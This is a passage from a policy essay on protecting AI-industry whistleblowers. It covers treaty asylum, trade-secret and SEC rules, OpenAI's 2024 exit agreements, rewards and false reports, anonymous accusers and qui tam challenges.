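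The ban on retaliation in *Article X* covers travel restrictions, but a government could stop all its leading AI researchers from travelling before any of them reported anything. It could argue that this wasn't retaliation because the rule protected trade secrets and applied to everyone. In 2025, the press reported that Chinese officials had advised prominent AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had held some employees' passports. The United States also restricts some travel by people with access to classified information.

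To close this gap, a treaty would have to protect the ability to leave in general. A total ban on travel restrictions would be unrealistic, since governments have secrets to guard, but states might accept a narrower duty to let any researcher and her immediate family leave within, say, 30 days of a request from the inspectorate. The request would still expose the researcher, because officials would see her name on it. The inspectorate could hide informants by requesting interviews abroad with a random group of staff every year.

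Researchers' families need protection as much as the researchers do. If the state let an engineer attend an interview in Geneva but kept her children at home, she would be no freer to talk than in her laboratory. Resolution 1441 included family members for this reason. *Article X* goes further by also protecting associates at risk, though moving a dozen relatives without attracting attention would be very difficult.

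The second danger is that a state will see an offer of asylum as a rival's attempt to recruit spies, by offering its best scientists money and a new home in exchange for secrets. This suspicion would be stronger with AI than it was with Iraq, because a researcher who defects also takes skills that her new country can use. A government offering asylum might even encourage weak accusations to attract talented people.

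Baker and colleagues argue that states may accept a formal whistleblower programme as legitimate, though they would never accept espionage, and may even help their employees talk to inspectors. That is more plausible if the rules keep rivals from benefiting. An international agency could receive the reports, a third country such as Switzerland could take in the informants, and informants could agree not to work for another frontier developer for a few years in return for a salary. The agency would then ask informants for evidence of a violation, and no rival would gain an employee. These conditions would make asylum less attractive to informants, but would also make it harder for their governments to dismiss them as traitors who had sold their skills.

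Even so, a state that was cheating would have a strong motive to call the programme espionage. Baker and colleagues propose routine visits to a secured building near the workplace, which would partly avoid this problem because nobody would have to emigrate to report. But the informant would go home the same evening, and her government could still reach her if it later worked out what she had said.

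A treaty could combine the two by letting any visitor ask for asylum in the building and requiring the host state to give her safe passage out of the country. Without safe passage, she could be stuck inside. Ecuador gave the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange asylum in its London embassy in 2012, but Britain wouldn't let him leave for Ecuador, and he stayed in the embassy for almost seven years. A host state that refused safe passage to an AI informant would at least be breaking the treaty publicly, and the other members could respond.

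## How can an informant report without exposing secrets?

Good evidence of a violation often contains other information that should stay secret. Suppose an engineer wants to report that her company misrepresented a test of how well its model can carry out cyberattacks. The 200-page file that proves it also explains how the company trained the model, reproduces conversations with real users and includes advice from the company's lawyers. An appendix lists the prompts that got the model past its safeguards, and the last chapter covers classified tests for a defence agency.

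The training methods are trade secrets, information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. LawAI argues that developers would invest less in research if their breakthroughs soon reached competitors. The users may have told the model about their health or their marriages. Legal privilege keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential, so that managers can ask frankly whether a plan is legal. The prompts could help an attacker even if they have no commercial value. Governments classify information because its release could damage national security, for example by revealing which attacks they can't detect.

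A regulator could probably establish the misrepresentation from a few of the 200 pages. Getting only those pages to the right official is difficult, and the law helps with only part of that task.

### Which disclosures does the law permit?

American law punishes the theft of trade secrets with up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added an exception for whistleblowers, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets* (2023). A person is immune from liability under trade secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include the secret in a sealed court filing, and use it in a retaliation lawsuit on similar terms.

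Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. A company that leaves it out can still sue, but it can't recover exemplary damages or legal fees from someone it failed to notify.

The immunity has several gaps. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, or reports of a danger if the informant doesn't suspect anything illegal. It wouldn't protect a report to an international inspectorate under an AI treaty, because the only officials it covers are American. Prosecutors might treat a report to a foreign government as economic espionage. The immunity also applies only to trade secret law, so a company could still sue for breach of a non-disclosure agreement. A company might also argue that an informant who hoped for an award didn't act "solely" to report a violation, though courts would probably reject that argument because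 Congress created the awards.

SEC Rule 21F-17 bans obstructing reports to the agency, which limits how companies can use some confidentiality agreements. According to the eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, the rule exempts agreements covering information related to a client's legal representation. It also lets SEC staff talk to an employee who has contacted them without getting consent from her company's lawyers. A federal court in New York rejected a claim that the SEC had exceeded its authority by applying the rule to any "person", National Law Review reports. In 2023 the SEC penalised a privately held energy company, Monolith Resources, under the rule, so a frontier developer can't avoid it by staying private.

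The penalties vary widely. J.P. Morgan's securities business paid $18 million in 2024 over agreements with its clients. The SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026) found that about 148 departing employees had signed agreements that purported to waive whistleblower awards in return for severance pay. Foot Locker paid $148,000, or about $1,000 per agreement. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) notes that the company had removed the clause before SEC staff contacted it, which counted in its favour. A frontier developer could easily afford a $148,000 fine, though it might care more about the publicity.

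Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about securities. It would help the engineer if her company had misled investors about the test, but not if she wanted to warn California's Attorney General about the danger. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would partly fill this gap by voiding contracts that waive the rights it creates.

European law is more open to public disclosure. Article 5 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive protects people who reveal a secret to expose misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, as long as they act to protect the general public interest. It doesn't require the conduct to be illegal or the recipient to be an official, so a report to a newspaper can qualify. It also has an exception for freedom of expression. But the engineer would find out whether a court considered her disclosure protected only after she had made it. Article 5 also provides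 no defence against criminal charges for revealing classified information.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, then a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper, as quoted by Willison, thought this was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

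The need to protect trade secrets can't justify terms that would have stopped a former employee from criticising OpenAI. Bullock and Arnold point out that these terms would have applied even to criticism based on public facts.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit documents had included a provision about cancelling equity, but wrote that he "did not know this was happening", according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then published leaked documents that cast doubt on his account. Business Insider reports that Altman's signature was on one of them, the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity. Vox found several passages in the papers that gave the company broad power over former employees' shares. Other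 senior executives had also signed documents that put equity at risk, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*.

Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause. But in April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov declared in a court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov wasn't a neutral witness, because he supported Elon Musk's side in a lawsuit against OpenAI and worked for its competitor Anthropic.

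Within days of the first report, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms and to remove them from its standard exit documents, according to a CNBC report quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*. It did not release former employees from agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them.

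Some insiders also filed a complaint with the SEC. On 1 July, a letter on their behalf asked its chair, Gary Gensler, to enforce the rules on non-disclosure agreements "swiftly and aggressively", in the words of the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up compensation that Congress intended as an incentive to report. It also alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.

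Senator Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman asking for the revised agreements, every request since 2023 from an employee who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigation. He set a deadline of 15 August. Neither side seems to have published any reply, and the SEC does not appear to have imposed a penalty over the agreements.

Publicity changed OpenAI's contracts faster than any regulator did. But neither the Defend Trade Secrets Act nor Rule 21F-17 protects people who give documents to the press, as Vox's sources did. A law that protects only confidential reports to officials would not have protected them either.

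### What developers now promise

OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before any other frontier developer, and has since expanded it from three pages to 13. In the January 2026 version, OpenAI (2026) tells staff they may always report to an outside authority without notifying the company. The policy names the SEC, Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline. It treats leaks to the media as misconduct, and it lists taking documents outside the company's IT system as theft "unless protected by law". An appendix for the EU explains when the law there protects public disclosure.

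AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer has published, and finds that it at least partly addresses eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But AIWI doubts that staff could enforce in court any promises that go beyond what the law requires. The policy also doesn't stop OpenAI from claiming legal privilege over discussions of a report, which could deprive an employee of evidence in a retaliation case.

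Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). In December 2025 it published a whistleblowing policy that is narrower than OpenAI's and covers reports that Anthropic has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing dangerous capabilities (AIWI, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*, 2025). As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy. They may have good policies that only their staff can read, but a researcher choosing between job offers can't compare them.

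### How do courts treat employees who take documents?

OpenAI's phrase "unless protected by law" means an engineer has to work out what the law protects. The Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't fully settle that question, because its immunity covers disclosing a secret but not breaking into a system to get one. American judges generally look at how an employee got the documents, how many she took, whom she gave them to and whether she needed them to report the violation.

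Mary Cafasso, a scientist at the defence contractor General Dynamics C4 Systems, copied almost 11 gigabytes of files before suing under the False Claims Act. The files included trade secrets and at least one patent application that the government had ordered to be kept secret. In 2011 the federal appeals court for the western states, including California, upheld a ruling that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. The court didn't decide whether whistleblowers should have an exception to such agreements. It said that even with one, she would have to show why she reasonably needed to remove the documents, which she couldn't do because she had taken far too much.

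Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a bank in San Diego, took documents he had used in his work and sent some to his mother for safekeeping. In 2017 a judge let him keep arguing that public policy justified this, because he might have reasonably believed he needed the documents to show wrongdoing. Erhart still had to fight the bank's claims for years.

The immunity in trade secret law may not spare an employee a lawsuit. In 2016 Timothy Loftus, a manager at the insurer Unum, took boxes of documents from the office and gave them to his lawyer. Unum sued, and Loftus asked a Massachusetts court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had taken the documents to report illegal conduct. The judge refused because nobody had yet established what was in them or how he meant to use them, and ordered him to return them. An engineer in his position would need money for a lawyer well before she could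 expect an award.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive sets a clearer rule. A person who makes a protected report isn't liable for how she acquired the information, unless acquiring it was itself a crime, such as hacking. Opening a file her job entitles her to read would normally be safe, but guessing a colleague's password would not. American legislators could adopt the same distinction, and perhaps require her to take only what she reasonably needs.

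### When can someone go to the press?

The European Court of Human Rights considered a leak to a journalist in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC, which helped multinational companies reduce their taxes. In 2012 he gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly clients' tax returns, and a television programme used some of them. The Luxembourg courts fined him €1,000, partly because they thought the documents added little to what an earlier leak had revealed.

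Halet argued that the fine violated his freedom of expression. The court used six criteria from its earlier cases: whether he had another effective channel, whether the information was authentic, whether he acted in good faith, how much the public gained from the disclosure, how much harm it did, and how severe the penalty was. The tax arrangements were lawful, so he had no violation to report to the authorities. The Luxembourg courts had accepted that going to the press was his only realistic option.

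The dispute was mostly about the benefit and harm of the disclosure. The judges counted the harm to PwC's reputation, to its clients' interests, and to the public's interest in professional secrecy. But they also held that information can be valuable to a public debate even after the debate has begun. By 12 votes to 5, they ruled that the public interest in the disclosure outweighed the harm and that Luxembourg had violated his rights.

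The Halet ruling could help an engineer in Europe who reveals a danger that breaks no law, but her case might be harder than his. The tax returns he disclosed could not help anyone carry out an attack, whereas a file that proves a model is dangerous might also explain how to misuse it. She would have a much better case if she told a journalist what the test had found but left out the prompts used in it.

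The ruling binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, which doesn't include the United States. The US Constitution limits how far the government can punish speech, but it doesn't stop a private company from firing an engineer who talks to a reporter.

### Why classified work needs separate channels

Frontier developers increasingly work for governments. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An engineer on classified work can't email what she knows to an ordinary regulator. Even if she reports a real danger, she could commit a crime by telling an official who lacks a security clearance or has no need to know. The immunity for trade secrets doesn't protect her, and the EU's Whistleblower Directive leaves national rules on classified information in place. US rules forbid officials to classify information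 to hide a violation of the law, but an employee who thinks they have done so can't declassify it herself.

Under a 1998 US law, an employee or contractor of an intelligence agency can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an independent official who investigates the agency from within and whose staff have security clearances. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress.

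A complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine was filed under this procedure in 2019. The inspector general found it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence didn't forward it to Congress within seven days. Congress received it only after weeks of public pressure. In AI cases, an inspector general who finds a complaint credible should be able to send it directly to Congress, since the head of the agency may have approved the project the complaint is about.

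The 2019 whistleblower wrote an unclassified letter and put the most sensitive material in a classified appendix. The engineer could divide her report in the same way, sending the civilian test results to an AI regulator and the last chapter to the defence agency's inspector general. The two offices would need permission to compare what they had received, because either half might not look serious on its own. She would also need a lawyer with a security clearance, or she might have to decide alone what she could legally tell anyone. An AI law could require the government to keep a list of cleared lawyers and clear more if necessary.

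### What should a receiving office look like?

If legislators set up the designated office or hotline that LawAI recommends, insiders would know where to report, and officials there could learn to handle sensitive files and judge technical claims. Before SB 53 passed, LawAI suggested the Bureau of Industry and Security as a natural choice if it continued to collect reports from frontier developers. Federal officials already risk prison if they reveal trade secrets they receive at work, which should reassure companies somewhat.

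This office should be the only protected recipient outside the company for attack details and model weights, but people should be able to report everything else to other authorities too. LawAI raises the option of making the office the only protected recipient for all reports, which would make companies even more comfortable. But an informant would then have nowhere else to go if the office ignored her, and political appointees could disable the whole system by leaving the office without staff.

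An office that stored evidence from every frontier developer would also attract spies. It could reduce this risk by collecting less. The engineer could tell the office where a file is and which pages matter, and the office could use its legal powers to demand the file from the company. She could also supply the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. If the company handed over an altered version, its hash wouldn't match. A hash wouldn't help if the company deleted every copy, so the office would also need the power to order the company to preserve records and to punish it for destroying them.

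| Sensitive material | What the engineer could send first | Who should see the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and model weights | The file's location, page numbers and hash | Technical staff of the receiving office, preferably on the company's premises |
| Users' conversations | The number and type of conversations, without names | Investigators, after someone has removed identifying details |
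| Lawyers' advice | A statement that the file contains it, without its contents | A separate team that removes privileged pages before investigators read the file |
| Prompts that defeat safeguards | The result of the test and how easily the safeguards failed | A few specialists, on computers with no internet connection |
| Results of classified tests | Nothing through ordinary channels | An inspector general with cleared staff |

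The order in which people report also affects how far a secret spreads. An internal report reveals the least, because the company already knows its own secrets. A report to a regulator reveals more, and going public reveals the most. The EU directive roughly follows this order, though it lets people go straight to an authority. According to OpenAI's summary, the directive can protect someone who goes public because she reasonably believes that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation, or that evidence would disappear.

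Legislators shouldn't require whistleblowers to report internally first. If an engineer's managers ordered a misrepresentation, an internal report would only give them time to delete the evidence. AIWI also points to a Supreme Court ruling that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation doesn't protect people who report only inside their company. It cites research in which internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, though that figure partly reflects how many people report internally first, so it doesn't measure the risk of reporting internally.

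If the regulator hasn't responded to a report within three months, or the danger is imminent, the law could let the informant tell the public what the danger is and what the company did about it. It shouldn't protect an informant who publishes attack instructions or model weights, because a regulator's inaction doesn't make those any safer to release.

### Do rewards encourage people to take too much?

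A reward can undermine these limits because any additional document might increase the informant's chance of being paid. Suppose the engineer has a 10% chance of a $15 million award. If copying another folder would raise her chance to 12%, the folder is worth $300,000 to her on average. She may not know what is in it, and her lawyer may want as much evidence as possible. She might copy thousands of users' conversations, or even model weights that a thief could steal from her laptop.

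Companies have good reason to object that rewards could encourage informants to take more files than they need, and Cafasso's copying of 11 gigabytes makes the objection plausible. But people also copy files for other reasons. An engineer may want them for a retaliation lawsuit if she expects to lose her job, or to preserve evidence if she expects a cover-up. The main studies of rewards measured lawsuits, settlements and fraud, so they can't show whether higher awards have this effect.

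A regulator could change the incentive by paying as much for a precise description as for the document. If the engineer's page numbers led investigators to the proof, she would earn the same percentage as if she had brought the file, without the risk of carrying it out of the building. The regulator could reduce the award of anyone who recklessly took unrelated secrets, and refuse to pay anyone who hacked into a system or offered the material to a competitor.

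These rules should allow for honest mistakes. Someone who copies a folder in a hurry can't read every page first, and a strict penalty could discourage her from saving evidence the company was about to delete. She could seal the copy and give it to her lawyer, who would pass on only the relevant pages. The immunity for trade secrets already covers a confidential disclosure to a lawyer made to report a suspected violation. But Loftus's case suggests she should contact the regulator soon afterwards, so that a court can see why she copied the documents.

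## What protects those who are accused?

Informants can be mistaken, and some of them lie. Suppose an engineer tells a regulator that her company's head of testing deleted the results of a failed safety test. If a storage fault actually destroyed the results, he could still lose his job during the investigation, and the company might postpone a release needlessly. A large award gives people another motive to make such an accusation.

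### When does a false report pay?

*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, by the economists Paolo Buccirossi, Giovanni Immordino and Giancarlo Spagnolo, models how rewards affect true and false reports. A reward increases what an employee can gain from a false report as well as a true one, because courts sometimes convict innocent companies. The effect of rewards therefore depends on how accurately courts distinguish true reports from false ones.

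In the model, a company decides whether to break the law, and an employee who knows what it did decides whether to report it. She receives a reward R if the court convicts the company and pays a penalty f if the court acquits it. Let a be the chance that the court convicts an innocent company, and b the chance that it acquits a guilty one. A true report pays if

(1 − b) × R > b × f

and a false report pays if

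a × R > (1 − a) × f

A good programme can make true reports worthwhile and still reward false ones. Suppose the reward is $15 million, the penalty for a rejected report is $1 million, and courts reject 10% of true reports and accept 10% of false ones. A true report is then worth $13.4 million on average to the employee who makes it. A false one is worth $600,000, so a dishonest employee would accuse an innocent company. A penalty above $1.67 million would stop her. So would cutting both error rates to 5%, because a false report would then lose her $200,000 on average.

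A penalty equal to the reward always works in the model, since the model assumes that courts are right more than half the time. But few employees could pay $15 million, so Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that the law also needs criminal penalties for fraudulent reports.

Wrongful fines harm innocent companies and weaken deterrence, because they reduce what a company saves by obeying the law. If the fine is $50 million and each reported company has a 10% chance of being misjudged, a guilty company expects to pay $45 million once an employee reports it. If employees never report innocent companies, obeying the law saves the full $45 million. If employees report every company, an innocent one expects to pay $5 million, so obeying saves only $40 million. A company that could earn $42 million by skipping a test would then skip it.

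Courts can convict fewer innocent companies by demanding stronger evidence, but they will then acquit more guilty ones. If they set the standard too high, nobody reports and every company breaks the law. Only greater accuracy reduces both errors, so Buccirossi and colleagues warn against reward programmes in countries with unreliable courts.

Retaliation makes a reward scheme harder to design because it punishes honest and dishonest employees alike. If an employee expects retaliation to cost her $1.5 million, no smaller reward will persuade her to report, even if the court never makes mistakes. Protection removes this cost for liars too, and a research review by Bigus and Momsen (2023) notes that it may encourage claims without merit. In one model that Buccirossi and colleagues discuss, unproductive employees file false claims to delay their dismissal. The remedy proposed with that model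 is to start protection only after a court has ruled on the claim. Buccirossi and colleagues object that a case can take years, during which the company could retaliate. Their objection is persuasive, because an honest employee would be unprotected when she most needed protection.

In the basic model, every report leads to a trial, and the employee knows for certain whether the company broke the law. In practice, agencies discard most tips without accusing anyone. Engineers also often aren't sure whether a violation occurred, and a penalty for lying would not prevent their honest mistakes.

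### Why vague AI duties make mistakes more likely

A court can check fairly easily whether a company declared a training run, but it is more likely to misjudge whether a test was "adequate", because experts may disagree. The table applies the same model to different invented error rates, with a $50 million fine, a $15 million reward and a $1 million penalty for a false report.

| Chance of each kind of error | Average value of a lie | Penalty needed to make lying unprofitable | What obeying the law saves if employees accuse everyone |
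|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | –$680,000 | $306,000 | $48 million |
| 10% | $600,000 | $1.67 million | $40 million |
| 35% | $4.6 million | $8.1 million | $15 million |

An undeclared training run might belong in the first row and an inadequate test in the last. A duty to test adequately is so vague that rewards for reporting violations would mostly fund disputes about what the law meant.

When duties are vague, honest people can also mistake lawful conduct for a violation. The legal scholar Amanda Rose, whom Buccirossi and colleagues quote, expects few outright fabrications under the SEC's programme but worries that a large bounty could make honest conduct look suspicious to employees. An engineer who dislikes a release decision could sincerely come to see it as a violation. After an accident, a court could make the same mistake about a judgement that had seemed reasonable at the time. An AI regulator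 could reduce these errors by publishing examples of adequate and inadequate tests, and by having independent experts review disputed tests before it accuses anyone.

### How common are malicious reports?

Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021) conclude in *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* that the evidence doesn't support the usual fears about meritless claims. The court records that Dey and colleagues studied support this conclusion, since the extra lawsuits that followed higher rewards don't seem to have been weaker than the others.

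Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, has tried to count the malicious cases. Its *False Narratives Around False Whistleblower Reporting* reports that whistleblowers filed 15,964 lawsuits under the False Claims Act between fiscal 1987 and 2023. In 121 of them, the defendant asked the court to make the whistleblower pay its legal fees, which the act allows if a claim was clearly frivolous or meant mainly to harass. Courts agreed in 43 cases. The firm gives these as 0.0076% and 0.0027% of all the lawsuits, but the correct figures are 0.76% and 0.27%.

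Even the corrected figures don't measure how many reports are false. A defendant can ask for fees only after winning a case that the government didn't join, and many may prefer not to spend more on lawyers. The count also leaves out companies that settle false claims to avoid a trial. On the other hand, most failed lawsuits are probably weak or mistaken rather than malicious. The data therefore suggest that courts seldom find malice, which is reassuring but doesn't show how often it occurs.

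Sending a tip costs much less than filing a lawsuit, but a tip that agency staff discard harms nobody outside the agency. The accused are most at risk when officials want to believe a report.

### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, arrived in Germany in 1999 and applied for asylum. He told German intelligence officers that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks, and that he had worked on them. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, where he was known as Curveball, but didn't let American officers question him.

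In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, described the laboratories to the UN Security Council as part of the case for war. He cited an eyewitness (Curveball) and several other sources. The others gave little independent support, and American officials had already identified one as a fabricator. Satellite photographs showed a wall where the trucks were supposed to drive in, but analysts suggested it was temporary or meant to deceive them.

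The laboratories didn't exist. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that virtually all the American intelligence about them had come from Curveball. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had invented the story to bring down Saddam Hussein.

Nobody had offered Curveball a share of a fine, so banning rewards would not have prevented his lie. Penalties for perjury would have been little use either, because the invasion began before anyone had proved that he lied. American officials needed to question him themselves and to give weight to the wall that contradicted his account.

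A similar error is possible under an AI treaty. A researcher seeking asylum might tell officials what they already suspect, that her government is running a secret project. Inspectors should ask her for details they can check, such as the building's location or the serial numbers of its chips. They should also find out whether two reports come from the same person. If two independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases, but a second source who repeats the first adds no evidence.

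### Should a court believe a paid witness?

A defence lawyer will ask a witness what she gains from a conviction, and a witness who could receive 30% of a $100 million fine stands to gain $30 million. American antitrust officials worried about witnesses having such a stake in 2011, when Congress was considering rewards for reporting cartels. Nyreröd and Spagnolo suggest paying the first informant and calling a second, who receives only leniency, to testify. This works for cartels because they involve several companies and many employees. Buccirossi and colleagues accept that the worry makes more sense for crimes with fewer witnesses. If only three people knew about a falsified AI test, prosecutors might have to build the case on documents.

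Jurors can take a witness's reward into account only if they know about it. In *Giglio v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury had not heard that a prosecutor had promised the main witness he would not be charged. In *United States v. Bagley* (1985), two witnesses had signed contracts with a federal agency that promised them money for useful information, and prosecutors hadn't told the defence. The court held that such a failure to disclose invalidates a conviction only if there is a reasonable probability that disclosure would have changed the result.

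These rules apply to criminal trials, but regulators would impose many AI penalties in civil cases. Legislators could require the regulator to tell the accused about any award or immunity that a witness has received or may claim. This would make informants who want to keep their awards secret less willing to testify, but that seems a fair trade-off for using their testimony against someone.

European judges have considered financial motives when deciding how strongly to protect a whistleblower. Iacob Guja, a press officer for Moldova's chief prosecutor, lost his job after giving a newspaper two letters, one of which suggested that a senior politician had interfered in a criminal case. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that his dismissal violated his freedom of expression. It said that someone who acts out of a grudge or for personal advantage, including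 money, would not deserve particularly strong protection. The court later applied the same test to Halet.

The judges were weighing Guja's freedom to speak against his duty of loyalty to his employer. Payment weakens an informant's case for speaking because she can no longer say she broke confidence purely for the public's benefit, but it doesn't make her report false. The preamble to the EU's Whistleblower Directive says that motives should be irrelevant to whether a person is protected. That is a better rule for reports to a regulator, which can protect a greedy informant from dismissal and still check her evidence with extra care.

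### When the accuser is anonymous

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives defendants in criminal trials the right to confront the witnesses against them. Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally can't use a witness's statement to investigators unless the witness testifies, or is unavailable and the defence has already had a chance to cross-examine her. An anonymous accusation to a whistleblower office would usually fail this test.

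Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights also gives defendants a right to question witnesses, though a more flexible one. In *Kostovski v. the Netherlands* (1989), Dutch courts had convicted a man of bank robbery largely on statements from two anonymous people whom the trial judges never saw. The European Court of Human Rights found this unfair, because a defendant who doesn't know who is accusing him can't show that the accuser is hostile or unreliable. In later cases the court has asked whether there was a good reason for anonymity, how much the conviction depended on the statement, and what other safeguards the defence had. The court also treats some large regulatory fines as criminal under Article 6, so companies facing heavy AI fines in Europe may be able to rely on parts of this protection.

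The judges in *Kostovski* accepted that police may use anonymous informants during an investigation, but objected to using the informants' statements as proof. An AI regulator could draw the same distinction. If an engineer reports anonymously that someone altered a test log, officials can demand the company's backup copy and compare the two. The files then prove the alteration, and the engineer may never have to testify. In the case of the missing test results, the backup system's records might reveal the storage fault before anyone accused the head of testing.

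Even an investigation needs some basis, since searches are intrusive. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police received an anonymous letter accusing a couple of dealing drugs. The Supreme Court said that the letter alone would not have justified a search warrant, but that the letter and the details police had confirmed, such as the couple's travel plans, together did. A regulator could ask for routine records based on one tip but confirm some of its details before searching an office.

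An informant can't always remain anonymous. In *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that the government could not conceal the name of an informant who had taken part in the alleged drug deal, because his testimony might have helped the defendant. If the engineer also had permission to edit the test log, the accused could reasonably argue that she had altered it herself. Prosecutors might then have to reveal her name or drop the case. A whistleblower office should warn informants about this before they report.

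### Can private citizens accuse on the government's behalf?

Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower can take a company to court even if no official thinks the accusation is worth pursuing. Clarissa Zafirov, a physician, sued her employer and related companies in 2019 for allegedly misrepresenting patients' conditions to get more money from Medicare. The government declined to join, and she pursued the case without it for five more years, according to National Law Review's *Qui Tam Survives* (2026).

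The companies argued that Zafirov's lawsuit violated three clauses of Article II of the Constitution: the Vesting Clause, which gives executive power to the President; the Take Care Clause, which requires him to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed; and the Appointments Clause, which sets out how the government appoints its officers. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle accepted the Appointments Clause argument and dismissed the case. National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025) reports her conclusion that Zafirov had appointed herself and had no right to do so.

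The Eleventh Circuit, an appeals court, reversed this decision on 1 September 2026. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that the judges didn't consider Zafirov an officer because she held no continuing position. Her role would end with the case, she could receive at most one payment, and nobody could take over from her. The judges didn't decide whether she exercised significant executive power, and they sent the other two arguments back to the lower court. In November the court revived another whistleblower's lawsuit for the same reason, according to Minsky's *11th Circ. Revives Fla. Small Biz Qui Tam After Key Ruling* (2026).

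Every federal appeals court that has ruled on these challenges has rejected them, but three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the question. The Third Circuit heard a challenge in the Janssen case in March 2026 and has since referred the case to mediation. Mondaq's *The Third Circuit Joins The FCA Constitutionality Debate* reports that one judge's questions suggested more concern about lawsuits the government hasn't joined than about the system as a whole.

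The strongest argument for the accused is that a private accuser gets paid only if she wins, whereas a public prosecutor is supposed to drop a weak case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amicus Brief U.S. ex rel. Taylor v. Healthcare Associates of Texas* (2026) argues that abuses led to the decline of similar private lawsuits in England. The chamber represents businesses that face these lawsuits, but the history is real, and Britain largely abolished its version of them in 1951.

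American officials can stop a bad case, which answers part of this objection. Brook Jackson sued over the conduct of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. The government at first declined to join her case, then later asked a court to dismiss her claims. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026). A government that at first declined to join must show good cause to step in later, and the whistleblower must receive notice and a chance to be heard before her case is dismissed. The same power could also protect a guilty company. The government argued that Jackson's claims lacked merit and that they conflicted with public-health policy. An administration that depended on an AI developer could use a similar policy argument to end a sound case against that developer.

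The Article II challenge doesn't threaten awards like the SEC's, because officials decide whom to accuse. A federal fine-insured bounty would be much more vulnerable to it, because private bounty hunters would bring the cases. Legislators who want a reward programme to survive in court should therefore leave the decision to prosecute with the regulator.

### Should an enforcer keep the fines?

Officials can also have money at stake. During Prohibition, the mayor of North College Hill, Ohio, tried people for alcohol offences. He was paid for a case only if he convicted the defendant, and the village kept part of the fines. He fined Ed Tumey $100 for possessing alcohol and received $12 for the conviction. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court held that a trial before a judge with a direct financial interest in convicting the defendant violates due process. In 1972 it extended this rule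 to a mayor who gained nothing personally but whose village relied on the fines he imposed.

The court has been more lenient towards officials who bring cases but don't decide them. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), it let a Labor Department office recover enforcement costs from the child-labour fines the office sought. A separate judge heard disputed cases, no official's salary depended on the fines, and the money came to less than 1% of the office's budget.

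The Senate's chip-smuggling bill could test the limits of that decision. A single $1 billion fine could bring the fund more than three times the 2025 budget of BIS, the export-control agency, and BIS could spend some of that money on other enforcement work. In disputed cases, an administrative judge recommends a penalty and the head of BIS makes the final decision. A company could argue that someone who both runs the agency and decides the fine is more like the mayor than the Labor Department's officials.

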